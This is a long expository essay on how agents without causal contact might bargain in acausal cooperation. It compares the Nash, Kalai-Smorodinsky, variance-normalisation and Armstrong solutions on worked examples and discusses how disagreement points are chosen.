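# Bargaining solutions, disagreement points and threats in acausal cooperation

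## What does it mean to bargain without contact?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact, so they cannot send each other messages, watch each other or punish a broken promise. Each may still act for the other's benefit, because it takes its own choice as evidence about what the other will choose, or because it expects the other to have predicted that choice. There are usually many ways to cooperate, some better for one side and some for the other, and the agents have to settle on the same one without discussing it. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with dividing the gains from an agreement, offers rules they could use to choose. Most of these rules start from a disagreement point, the outcome if there is no agreement. Under such rules, an agent can often get a larger share by threatening to make that outcome worse for the other.

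### Two copies of one program

Two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. Each copy therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the copies follow causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its act would cause, both defect and get 3.

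Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks its acts by how good an outcome it should expect given that it performs them. The copies run the same code on the same input, so each can be sure that the other will make the same choice. Each therefore expects 4 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects, so it cooperates. The argument does not require certainty. If a copy thinks that the other will match its choice with probability *p*, its expected utility is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 3/4.

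Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this reasoning is sound. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, rejects the causal theory but notes that it has more support among professional philosophers. In one survey, about 30% took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, the best-known case that divides the theories, and about 20% took the other side. According to the causal answer, the copies have no gains to divide, so how to divide them is a question mainly for people who accept the evidential answer or something close to it.

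Oesterheld's main illustration is a donation game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for cooperation of this kind. Twenty people receive the same letter and answer C or D without conferring. Each C adds 2 dollars to every other player's payoff, and each D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Each player gets 5 dollars if all send D and 38 dollars if all send C. If the players are near-copies with small differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory or a letter in a different font, their answers will still very probably match. Even a fairly weak link between their answers is enough to favor C, because there are 19 other players. Sending C has the higher expected payoff if it raises each other player's chance of sending C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

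Learning what the other players will do can remove the link between your choice and theirs, however. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predictions who tells you, as you hand in your C, that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own answer is now almost no further evidence about theirs, so you no longer have a reason to cooperate. The others defect because they have all heard a similar forecast. They would all have done better if everyone had committed in advance to ignoring the postal worker.

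### ECL and acausal trade

If a weak correlation is enough for twenty players to cooperate, a minute one might be enough for a vast number. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) builds on this idea. The universe is probably much larger than the part anyone here can reach, and some of its inhabitants presumably think about choices much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can produce either one more unit of utility by her own lights or 100 units for distant agents who care about other things. Far away, someone who cares about art lives among plenty of art and plenty of misery, and could easily relieve the misery. If the two think alike, the suffering-reducer's generosity is evidence that the art-lover is generous too, and both benefit.

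Whether this is worthwhile depends on whom one's choice is evidence about. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and a co-author describe a toy case with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can take 1 dollar for its own values or spread 3 dollars evenly over everybody's. Your choice raises the chance that another agent chooses the same by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Taking the dollar brings your values about 21 dollars in expectation, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also take theirs. Spreading the money brings about 30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. If the 0.001 were 0.0006 instead, taking the dollar would be better. The result depends on the ratio of the correlations and hardly at all on their absolute strength. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*,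 thinks the ratio is probably unfavourable to cooperation. In the model he sketches, agents should expect to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced ones too. If he is right, ECL may produce few gains to divide.

In acausal trade, prediction links the agents. One agent models another, in the extreme case by simulating it, and follows a policy such as "I do this for you if I predict that you do that for me". The predictions both settle the terms and enforce them, because an agent that intended to cheat would reveal this in the simulation and get nothing. ECL has no such enforcement and doesn't require reciprocity. Nguyen and a co-author give an example of three agents in a ring, each able to give money only to the next, so that no two can benefit each other. If all three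 reason alike, an agent that gives has evidence that the agent before it gives too. The agents' options can also look different. One agent might give by clapping its hands, as long as it thinks of the choice as one between keeping and giving.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the most detailed formal treatment of ECL, Treutlein (2023) says that humans may be capable of ECL, whereas acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He nevertheless sees no principled distinction between the two. Suppose the other agent is similar to you but not identical, and its situation differs somewhat from yours. To know what your cooperating would indicate about it, you have to work out what it would conclude in its situation, while it tries to work out the same about you. You cannot first write down your beliefs about its response to each of your actions and then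 pick the best action, because committing to respond in a certain way may already change what you ought to believe. This is quite close to negotiating with a model of the other party. Treutlein quotes a comment on an earlier draft in which Max Daniel connected this interdependence with his scepticism about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

### Why the agents need a rule

Agents who differ have something to bargain over, unlike two copies in a symmetric game, who make the same choice and get the same payoff. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. They live in separate places, and each cares about what happens in both. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two of them spend on her aims. Bob's utility has diminishing returns in each place, where *x* units spent on his aims give him √(2*x*). If both spend everything on themselves,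 Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

They can do better, because the first few units spent on Bob's aims in Alice's region are worth a lot to him and take little from her. If each of them spends 2 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. If each spends 1.5 units on Bob's aims, she gets 12 and he gets about 3.46. Both of them do better than they would alone under either arrangement, or with any other equal amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units. Alice would like the low end of that range and Bob the high end. If they could talk, they would haggle until they settled on an amount. Without contact, each has to work out alone which arrangement the other is working out. Even an agent that has firmly decided to cooperate still has to know how many units to give.

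### The vocabulary, on one small game

The running game below is another of Treutlein's examples. It has only six outcomes, which makes it small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. Each cell shows player 1's utility, then player 2's.

| | a1 (cooperate) | a2 (defect) | a3 (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 (cooperate) | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| b2 (defect) | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

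Without its last column this is the prisoner's dilemma of the two copies, with b1 and a1 as the cooperative actions. (Treutlein's wording assigns the letters to the players the other way round, but only with player 1 on the rows does the game have the equilibrium that he describes.)

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Row b2 gives player 1 one more than b1 in every column, and column a2 is player 2's best reply to either row. The only equilibrium is therefore b2 with a2, which yields (3, 3), although (4, 4) is better for both. Column a3 never helps player 2, so its only use is to hurt or threaten player 1. If player 1 plays b2, moving from a2 to a3 lowers player 2's payoff by one and player 1's by six.

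The numbers are utilities, which represent an agent's preferences over outcomes and gambles and have no natural unit or zero. If we multiply all of player 1's numbers by ten and add seven, player 1's choices stay exactly the same. So the two 4s in the top left cell don't mean that the players do equally well there, and a rule that depended on such a comparison would need further justification.

The feasible set contains every combination of expected utilities that the players can bring about together, including by randomising. For example, if player 1 plays b1 and player 2 tosses a fair coin between a1 and a2, their expected utilities are (3, 4.5). The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In this game, it consists of two straight line segments, one from (2, 5) to (4, 4) and the other from (4, 4) to (5, 2).

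The disagreement point, written *d*, is the pair of utilities the players are assumed to receive if they don't agree. If they would otherwise play the equilibrium, *d* is (3, 3), though that is only one candidate. Individual rationality requires that no agent get less than its disagreement utility. When *d* is (3, 3), this rules out (5, 2), because player 2 would lose one unit by cooperating. The rest of the frontier runs from (3, 4.5) through (4, 4) to (4.5, 3), so even in this nearly symmetric game the players can disagree about which point to choose.

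An agent's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Player 2 can secure 3 by playing a2, but player 1 can secure only −3, which it gets when it plays b2 and player 2 plays a3. The players seem to be in equal positions at the equilibrium, but player 2 can push player 1's payoff far below 3, and player 1 cannot do the same to player 2.

Additive separability is the assumption that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions, one from each agent's action. It suits agents in disconnected regions, where one agent's action does not change the effect of another's. It fails for an agent who cares about average happiness across all regions, or for whom a good has diminishing returns in its total amount across regions. The assumption holds in the first two columns of the table, where choosing b1 over b2 lowers player 1's utility by one unit and raises player 2's by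 two. In column a3, the same choice does not raise player 2's utility, so theorems that assume additive separability do not cover the whole game.

Utility is transferable if agents can pay each other in a currency worth the same to all. The players could then choose (4, 4), the cell with the largest total, and player 2 could pay player 1 one unit to reach (5, 3). Without such a currency they cannot reach (5, 3), because player 2 can get at most 2 when player 1 gets 5. Agents in distant parts of the universe cannot send each other payments, and Treutlein does not assume that their utilities share a common currency.

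### Is it bargaining at all?

Treutlein offers three reasons for treating ECL as a bargaining problem. One is that any method has to choose among possible compromises, whether or not it is called bargaining. Oesterheld had suggested putting everyone's utility function on a common scale, for instance by giving each the same variance, and then maximising the sum. Treutlein gives a small game in which this fails. If both players follow their own interests, each gets 0, which is the best player 1 can get anywhere in the game. The normalised sum is highest at an outcome that gives player 1 −1 and player 2 3. Player 1 would lose by accepting this compromise, so an agent who can foresee the result will not take part. A bargaining model includes the disagreement point from the start and requires that nobody end up below it.

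A bargaining solution may also be a focal point, an option that people who cannot communicate converge on because it stands out. If a rule follows from a few axioms that almost anyone would accept, an agent that looks for such a rule and finds it has some evidence that similar agents will find the same one. Other things equal, distant agents are more likely to discover the rules that economists have already discovered. Treutlein admits that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility, with no equilibrium analysis to support it. The argument also weakens if several rules have attractive axioms, since agents who agree on the method may still choose different rules.

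His remaining reason is that ECL is close to acausal trade. If forming beliefs about a similar agent already involves something like negotiating with a model of it, negotiation theory may be relevant to what those beliefs should be, even when neither party intends to negotiate.

Still, agents in ECL don't negotiate with each other. Each agent forms beliefs about what others do given each of its own actions, and then acts. In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point describes what happens after talks break down. ECL has no talks to break down, and Treutlein grants that it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. This objection does little to weaken the idea of a focal point, which requires only a rule that many agents can find. It is a bigger problem for bargaining rules that take the disagreement point *d* as an input, as most do.

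One can answer that an agent deciding whether to cooperate must compare cooperation with what it should expect if it declines. This is easy to determine for exact copies, because a copy that defects should expect the other to defect too, which gives it a payoff of 3. If the agents are only similar, one agent's refusal might be evidence that everyone refuses, or that the rest cooperate without it. The standard model excludes the second possibility because it assumes that one refusal leads all players to take their disagreement actions, and Treutlein counts this as a separate defect of the model. Unlike someone in an ordinary negotiation, who can turn down an offer and see what happens, Player 1 in the running game has to work out by reasoning alone what refusal would lead to, and the table contains both (3, 3) and (−3, 2).

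## Which bargaining solutions have been proposed, and what do they recommend?

Suppose the agents have settled what refusal would lead to. In the running game, let *d* be the equilibrium, (3, 3). For Alice and Bob, with their 10 and 5 units of a resource, let it be (10, √10), which is what they get without cooperating. Agents who agree on *d* still have to pick a point on the Pareto frontier. There are four main proposals for how to do this. (The coco value and the ROSE value, two rules designed around threats, do not take *d* as given.)

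### One exchange rate for everybody

Oesterheld argues that agents get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The reason for using a weighted sum comes from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise ranks plans by expected utility, and never ranks one plan above another unless someone prefers the first, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

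The resource example shows why both agents should use the same weight. Let the sum be Alice's utility plus *w* times Bob's. Spending *x* units on Bob's aims in one region costs Alice *x* and gives Bob √(2*x*), so the sum is highest when √(2*x*) = *w*. An agent using weight *w* therefore spends *w*²/2 units on Bob's aims. If each favours their own side, with Alice using a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 3, she spends 0.5 units on his aims, he spends 4.5, and they end up with utilities of 10 and 4. If both had used a weight of about 2.24, each would have spent 2.5 units on Bob's aims. Alice would still have 10, but Bob would have 4.47.

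The waste comes from unequal trade-off rates. With the mismatched weights, a little extra spending on Bob's aims in Alice's region is worth about 1 per unit to him, but only about 1/3 per unit in his own region. If Alice spends slightly more on Bob's aims and he spends the same amount more on hers, she breaks even and he gains.

Oesterheld argued for this informally, and Treutlein proves it. If utilities are additively separable and everyone maximises the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. Suppose also that each agent's individual feasible set, the combinations of utilities it can produce for everyone from its own region, has a smooth boundary. Then if agents use different weights, some of them could be made better off without making anyone worse off. Smoothness matters because at a corner an agent would choose the same point under many different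 weights. In the running game, (4, 4) is a corner, and any weight on player 2's utility between 1/2 and 2 leads to it.

Once Alice and Bob know *w*, each can work out what to do at home without keeping track of the other. But the theorem doesn't determine what *w* should be or require it to be fair. They would also reach the frontier if both used a weight of 0.1, which leaves Bob with 0.2. Both do better than they would alone only if *w* lies between about 1.58 and 2.24. By the converse of the theorem, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, so a rule that picks a point also fixes the weights, and we can compare all four proposals by the *w* they give.

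### Normalising by variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend setting the weights so that every utility function has the same variance. Variance measures how widely an agent's utilities spread around their average, so the method scales down utilities that vary a lot and scales up those that vary little. They claim this most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". As Treutlein describes their argument, people submit utility functions as votes, and under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, each vote is equally likely to change which option wins.

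Oesterheld mentions variance normalisation as a promising way to set the weights of a compromise, but doesn't commit to it. He had already rejected the simpler method of scaling each utility function from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best. If a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences used that method, the millionaire would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Treutlein makes the same objection to variance normalisation. His example is the following game, where player 1 chooses the row.

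| | a2 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| b1 | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

If all four cells are equally likely, player 1's average is −2 and player 2's is 1. The squared distances from the average add up to 10 for each player, so the two utility functions have the same variance and normalising does not change their relative scale. The rule then picks the cell with the largest total, b1 with a2, where player 1 gets −1 instead of 0.

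The rule also fails in the resource example, where both sides can gain. If every division of Alice's units and of Bob's is equally likely, her utility has a standard deviation of about 3.23 and his about 1.29. The ratio gives *w* = 2.5. Each then spends 3.125 units on Bob's aims, which leaves Alice with 8.75, well below the 10 she has alone. The previous example could be called a poor test because Player 1 already has its best possible payoff when both follow their own interests. It has nothing to gain from a bargain, and Treutlein's own bargaining model excludes such cases.

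The rule has a more worrying problem in the running game. With all six cells equally likely, it picks (2, 5), which leaves player 1 below its equilibrium payoff of 3 even though (4, 4) is available. This happens because column a3, which never helps player 2, spreads player 1's payoffs so widely that one unit for player 2 counts as much as about three for player 1. Without that column, the same rule picks (4, 4). So player 2 benefits from having a harmful option that it would never want to use and hasn't threatened to use.

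A defender could say that agents should choose the rule before they know their own position, and accept losses in some games for gains in others. Treutlein replies that even very ignorant agents have some beliefs about what the compromise will bring them, and will stay out if they expect it to be bad for them. He suspects, but doesn't prove, that every method that sets the weights first, instead of picking a point on the frontier, will have a similar problem.

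### The Nash solution

The Nash bargaining solution picks the point directly. Among the feasible outcomes that leave no agent below *d*, it takes the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

The scale of the utilities doesn't matter. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

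In the resource example, Alice spends about 8.15 of her units on her own aims, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his on Alice's aims. She gets 11.31 and he gets 3.84, so their gains are 1.31 and 0.68. The difference between these gains means nothing, because the units of the two utilities are arbitrary. The rule equalises percentage changes, so a small move along the frontier from this point that raised Alice's gain by 1% would lower Bob's by about 1%. The corresponding weight is *w* = 1.92.

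In the running game, the product of the players' gains at (4, 4) is 1 × 1 = 1. Along the frontier from (4, 4) toward (2, 5), player 1 loses two units for every unit player 2 gains. The product falls, reaching zero at the halfway point, (3, 4.5), where player 1's gain is zero. By symmetry, it also falls in the other direction, so the solution is (4, 4).

The usual defence of maximising the product starts from conditions that any good rule should meet. The rule should leave nobody below *d*, leave no gains unclaimed, and give the same result however one scales the utilities. It should also treat players alike, so that swapping their labels only swaps their payoffs. Many rules meet all these conditions, but adding the economist Terje Lensberg's stability axiom, the one Treutlein finds most attractive, leaves only the Nash solution. Suppose three players have reached a solution, and players 1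 and 2 then renegotiate everything still open between them while player 3's payoff stays fixed. The axiom requires that the same rule give players 1 and 2 the payoffs they already had, and likewise for any other group in a larger bargain.

A better-known axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, leads to the same result. Under this axiom, if some options are removed but the original solution is still available, it should remain the solution.

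Under the condition that labels don't matter, the rule depends only on the combined feasible set, not on how much each agent contributed to it. Treutlein thinks a fair outcome should depend on contributions, and admits that this condition leaves them out.

A different argument for the product comes from haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, two players take turns proposing a division, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose that after each refusal there is a small probability *p* that talks collapse and both get *d*. The game has exactly one equilibrium in which each player's plan is best at every stage, and in it each offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless. If player 1 always proposes *x* and player 2 always proposes *y*, this means that

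*y*₁ − *d*₁ = (1 − *p*)(*x*₁ − *d*₁) and *x*₂ − *d*₂ = (1 − *p*)(*y*₂ − *d*₂).

Multiplying the first equation by player 2's gain under *y* and the second by player 1's gain under *x* makes the right-hand sides identical, so the product of the players' gains is the same for both proposals. The two proposals therefore lie on either side of the point on the frontier where this product is largest, and both converge to it as *p* shrinks to zero. That point is the Nash solution, so self-interested bargaining leads to it without any appeal to fairness.

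ECL involves no offers or refusals. Treutlein hopes that a theory of acausal bargaining would still give similar results, but notes that economists have so far derived such results only for parties in contact with each other.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their alternative in 1975. Let *U* be the best payoff an agent could possibly get. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the frontier where the fraction

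(*x* − *d*) / (*U* − *d*)

is the same for every agent. In the running game each player's best payoff is 5, so each could gain at most 2. At (4, 4) both get half of that, and the rule agrees with Nash's.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ if we remove every outcome that gives player 1 more than 4. The Nash solution stays at (4, 4), as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (3.6, 4.2) because player 1's best possible gain has fallen from 2 to 1, while player 2's is still 2. At that point, each player gets 60% of their best possible gain.

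Its supporters regard this sensitivity as a virtue. Their central axiom is individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less when new options raise its best possible payoff and leave everyone else's best payoff unchanged. The Nash solution doesn't guarantee this. Treutlein isn't persuaded that individual monotonicity has much to do with fairness. He thinks fairness between two agents means splitting the gains equally or according to power, and that an equal split makes sense only if the agents share a currency.

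His main objection concerns agents with the same goal. Players 1 and 2 have identical utility functions, player 3 has a different one, and *d* is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces one extra unit, which they can divide between the shared goal and player 3's. Each player could gain at most 1, so Kalai-Smorodinsky splits the unit in half and gives (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). Treutlein thinks this shortchanges players 1 and 2, since three players with separate goals would have got a third each, and the two of them together would have had two thirds. The Nash solution gives their goal exactly that. If *g* is the part that goes to the shared goal, the product is *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*), which is highest at *g* = 2/3, so the result is about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (He prints 2.3 for player 3, apparently a slip, because player 3 would then gain more than the whole unit.)

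Whether this favours Nash depends on how one counts agents. If players 1 and 2 were a single agent, the Nash solution would also split the unit in half. So one has to decide whether a civilisation of like-minded people is one player or billions before applying the Nash solution, but not before applying Kalai-Smorodinsky. There is a case for counting each person separately, since Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes the ideal compromise as one that reflects how values are distributed among all the cooperators. A variant of the Nash solution raises each agent's gain to its own power before multiplying the gains. This can reflect any such count, but the agents would have to agree on the powers.

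The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also ambiguous about what counts as an agent's best possible payoff. Treutlein takes the best outcome in the entire feasible set, which is 15 for Alice, with Bob working only for her, and 7.63 for Bob. The solution then gives them 10.96 and 4.02, so each receives about 19% of a best gain that the other would never have agreed to. If we instead count only outcomes in which the other party does at least as well as at *d*, the best gains shrink to 2.5 for Alice and 1.31 for Bob, and the solution gives them 11.30 and 3.85, almost exactly the Nash outcome. The choice also affects whether the solution satisfies one of the axioms Treutlein lists for the many-player version, which requires that each of *n* agents get at least 1/*n* of its best gain. With two agents that means at least half, and here only the second reading satisfies it.

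### Armstrong's rule

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) first considers the bargainers' relative power. He imagines a bargain between a galactic republic and a slug that may or may not own one leaf. If they put their utilities on a common scale that ignores what each can do, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes to the slug, which the republic will not accept.

Armstrong suggests that people in a trade are really offering each other influence over their decisions. He therefore sets each agent's utility to 0 at the disagreement point *d* and to 1 at the outcome it would get if it also controlled the other's choices. The agents then maximise the sum of these utilities. Controlling the slug's choices would gain the republic only a leaf, while controlling the republic's would gain the slug a galaxy devoted to growing leaves. Because the rule counts these gains equally, it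 scales up the republic's utility so much that the republic's preferences dominate the sum.

Armstrong uses the same scale as Kalai and Smorodinsky, but he maximises the sum of the two agents' scaled utilities where they equalise them. He defends this by considering an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet, and so might think itself equally likely to be on either side of any given bargain. If the equalising rule gives both agents *h* and Armstrong's gives them *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*, because his rule picks the largest sum. The agent can therefore expect (*x* + *y*)/2 under his rule, which is at least *h*.

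In the running game, his rule also gives (4, 4). In the resource example, control over Bob's choices is worth 5 to Alice, and control over Alice's choices is worth 4.47 to Bob, so *w* is 5/4.47, or about 1.12. Each of them spends only about 0.63 units on Bob's aims. Alice gets 13.75 and Bob gets 2.24, which is less than the 3.16 he would have had alone.

Armstrong acknowledges that his rule can leave an agent below *d*, but he expects this to be rare and points out that no agent can lose more than the most it could have gained. One could restrict the rule to prevent such losses, but he thinks agents who don't know whom they will face would then do worse on average.

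Commenters on the post found simpler cases with troubling results. In one of Wei Dai's cases, Alice and Bob own one unit of a resource each. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob cares much less about anything beyond his first unit and nothing at all beyond 1.9. Because Bob can gain so little from extra resources, the rule multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1. Armstrong accepted the calculation. In another of Wei Dai's cases, Alice and Carol both value every unit equally, and Alice owns slightly more. The rule gives everything to whoever owns more, so Alice gets it all. Another commenter added that Alice would then have to turn down a gift that made both of them richer if it put Carol ahead.

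Armstrong replied that when the frontier is a straight line, any rule that maximises a sum will nearly always pick one end of it. He saw no harm in that, since utilities already account for risk aversion. This defence depends on the argument about averages, which has a gap because the rule rescales an agent's utility for each new partner. The values *x* in one bargain and *y* in its mirror image may therefore be in different units, and their average may not reflect how well the agent will do. One commenter compared this to the two envelopes paradox, in which a similar average seems to show that you should always swap envelopes. Wei Dai also described an Alice who is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer, to whom she would lose everything, or someone with almost nothing, from whom she would gain a little. Armstrong answered that he had assumed complete ignorance about future partners,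 and that Alice, who knows more, would prefer Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Treutlein rejects Armstrong's rule because it doesn't guarantee everyone a gain. He adds that maximising a sum doesn't make the rule special, because every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. Uncertainty about partners doesn't favour it either, since one can apply the Nash solution to expected utilities across all the bargains an agent might face.

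Three of the four rules (Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Armstrong's own) are vulnerable to agents that lie about their utility functions. Armstrong calls this problem "very severe" in a follow-up post, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*. Agents without contact can't lie to each other, but an agent that expects others to predict it might profit by changing what it wants. A commenter raised this possibility about Armstrong's rule.

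Here are the recommendations side by side. For variance normalisation, every cell or division counts as equally likely.

| Rule | *w* | Alice | Bob | Running game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | – | 10 | 3.16 | 3, 3 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.50 | 8.75 | 5.00 | 2, 5 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 4, 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, best of all outcomes | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 | 4, 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, best acceptable outcome | 1.92 | 11.30 | 3.85 | 4, 4 |
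| Armstrong | 1.12 | 13.75 | 2.24 | 4, 4 |

Alice would not join a compromise based on variance normalisation, and Bob would not join one based on Armstrong's rule. If everyone included in a compromise must want to join it, that leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

### Is the Nash solution the likelier focal point?

Treutlein thinks that distant agents are more likely to converge on Nash's rule than on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, for several reasons. Maximising the product of the gains is a simple idea, and several sets of axioms and models of haggling lead to it. Kalai-Smorodinsky also has support of both kinds, but less, and its axioms for more than two agents look contrived to him. He also searched Google Scholar for various phrases about the two solutions and consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash.

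The number of papers on Nash's solution is weak evidence, as Treutlein partly concedes. Nash published first and has the more famous name, so later economists had reason to work on his solution whatever its merits. Thousands of papers that grew out of one famous article are little evidence of what happens where nobody wrote that article. The models of haggling may also not be fully independent evidence, since the economists who built them already knew which answer would be interesting to reach.

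This accident of history might still help agents whose past is so close to ours that they had their own equivalent of Nash. But such agents probably share many of our values too, and so have little to trade with us. The partners who matter most in ECL have different values, and their history is less likely to include the same accident.

The remaining argument for the Nash solution is that it is simple and can be derived in several separate ways, which has some force. An agent can reach the product rule through independence of irrelevant alternatives, through Lensberg's stability axiom or by analysing offers and refusals, so someone who distrusts one derivation can use another. The Nash solution is also continuous, so a small error about the feasible set or about *d* changes the answer only a little. This matters a great deal to agents who have to guess at each other's situations. Under Armstrong's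 rule, by contrast, slightly more wealth can decide who gets everything. Treutlein believes that Kalai-Smorodinsky is continuous too, though he hasn't checked.

However, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule that everyone gets the same fraction of their best possible gain is simple, and many people would find it easier to justify to a stranger than maximizing a product of utilities. Armstrong, who had studied both, complained that the product "makes no intrinsic sense at all". Kalai-Smorodinsky's weakness as a focal point may be due more to ambiguity about the best possible gain, because agents who both chose the rule could still apply it differently.

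Agents who agree on the Nash solution may still not know what to do. Treutlein describes a game in which each of two players, acting alone, can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, within limits, and the disagreement point *d* is (0, 0). The solution is (1, 1), but the players can reach it in many ways. Player 1 might contribute (2, −1), expecting player 2 to contribute (−1, 2). If player 2 contributes (0.5, 0.5) instead, the total is (2.5, −0.5), and player 2 is worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, because they require both players' individual frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. When they do arise, the even split of (0.5, 0.5) is an obvious contribution for both players to converge on.

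The case for Nash as the more likely focal point is therefore moderate, and the choice of rule matters more in some games than in others. The two surviving rules agree exactly in the running game and differ by at most about a third of a unit for Alice and Bob, although agents who follow different rules can do worse in other games. But both rules measure gains from *d*, so agents who agree on the rule and disagree about *d* can still reach very different solutions.

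## What counts as having no agreement?

The calculations so far have assumed that, without an agreement, every agent pursues its own values, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein considers this a plausible choice of *d* for ECL but ends up with doubts, because in some three-player games every outcome that gives all players at least their equilibrium payoffs would prompt some group to leave. Others have suggested a fallback that the agents coordinate through a shared random signal, or one based on what happens when real bargaining fails. None of these proposals involves an agent choosing its fallback to influence the bargain.

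### Everyone looks after their own values

Many games have more than one equilibrium, so "the equilibrium" often fails to identify a single *d*. Additive separability removes most of this ambiguity. With it, and if the others' choices are independent of Alice's, her action changes only her own contribution to her utility. Her best action is therefore the one that does most for her values in her own region, whatever the others do, and the same holds for everyone else. Ambiguity remains only when someone has several equally good best actions. If Alice had two equally good ways to spend her resources and one also helped Bob, Bob's disagreement utility would depend on which she picked.

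Without separability, the choice of which equilibrium serves as *d* can greatly affect the bargaining outcome. Suppose two distant civilisations both want at least one copy of some archive to exist somewhere. Each gets 3 if there is a copy anywhere, and loses 1 if it makes one itself. If the first makes a copy, the second has no reason to, and they get (2, 3). If the second makes it, they get (3, 2). In a third equilibrium, each makes a copy with probability 2/3 and both expect 2. The points (2, 3) and (3, 2) are on the Pareto frontier, so choosing either one as *d* leaves nothing to bargain over.

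This fallback can apply to agents in ECL, who take correlations seriously, as well as to agents who ignore them. Treutlein can justify this with the dependency equilibrium, a concept he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is best given what that action indicates about the others, as when the two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the joint belief treats everyone's actions as independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. So even agents who reason evidentially would look after their own values if they thought their choices were no evidence of what the others would do.

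An agent in ECL treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do, so it needs to know what a refusal would indicate. Spohn proved that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein extended the result to many players. Suppose an agent believes that everyone will almost certainly play their part in the compromise, and that otherwise everyone will play the Nash equilibrium. (The probability of the second case can be arbitrarily small but not zero, because an action with zero probability indicates nothing.) If the agent finds itself refusing, it must be in the second case, so it expects the others to play the equilibrium too. It can then get no more than *d*, and it does at least as well by cooperating.

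The Nash bargaining solution measured from this *d* therefore passes the test, as do a great many other outcomes. Treutlein grants that the test does little to narrow down what agents should believe. The theorem shows that such beliefs are coherent, but it gives no reason to think that one agent's refusal really would be evidence that everyone refuses.

This *d* nearly always leaves room for a deal. An agent that is already maximizing its own values can usually make a first small concession while losing almost nothing by those values, as Alice can with Bob. The economist Robin Hanson called this "marginal charity". How much an agent can concede before it loses much depends on the shape of its own frontier. If the frontier bends sharply near *d*, the losses become significant almost as soon as the agent starts conceding.

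### When nobody knows who else exists

Alice and Bob know each other's resources and values, but agents in ECL would have to guess at both. Treutlein so adapts Harsanyi's method for games in which players lack such information. The model has *n* players, each a civilisation in its own region. Each player has a type, which determines its values and what it can do for the other players' values. All players start with the same probabilities for who has which type, and then each learns its own type and updates.

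Write p(t′|t) for the probability that a player of type *t* gives to any other player's having type t′. Write u(t′,t) for what a player of type t′ contributes to the utility of a player of type *t*. The expected utility of type *t* is then

EU(t) = u(t,t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′|t) u(t′,t),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the player does for its own values at home, and the second is what it expects from the other *n* − 1 players. The equilibrium carries over unchanged. Each type does whatever makes u(t,t) largest, and *d* now lists the expected utility that each type gets when they all do so. It makes no difference whether a player imagines changing its action alone or together with everyone of its type, because the same action is best either way.

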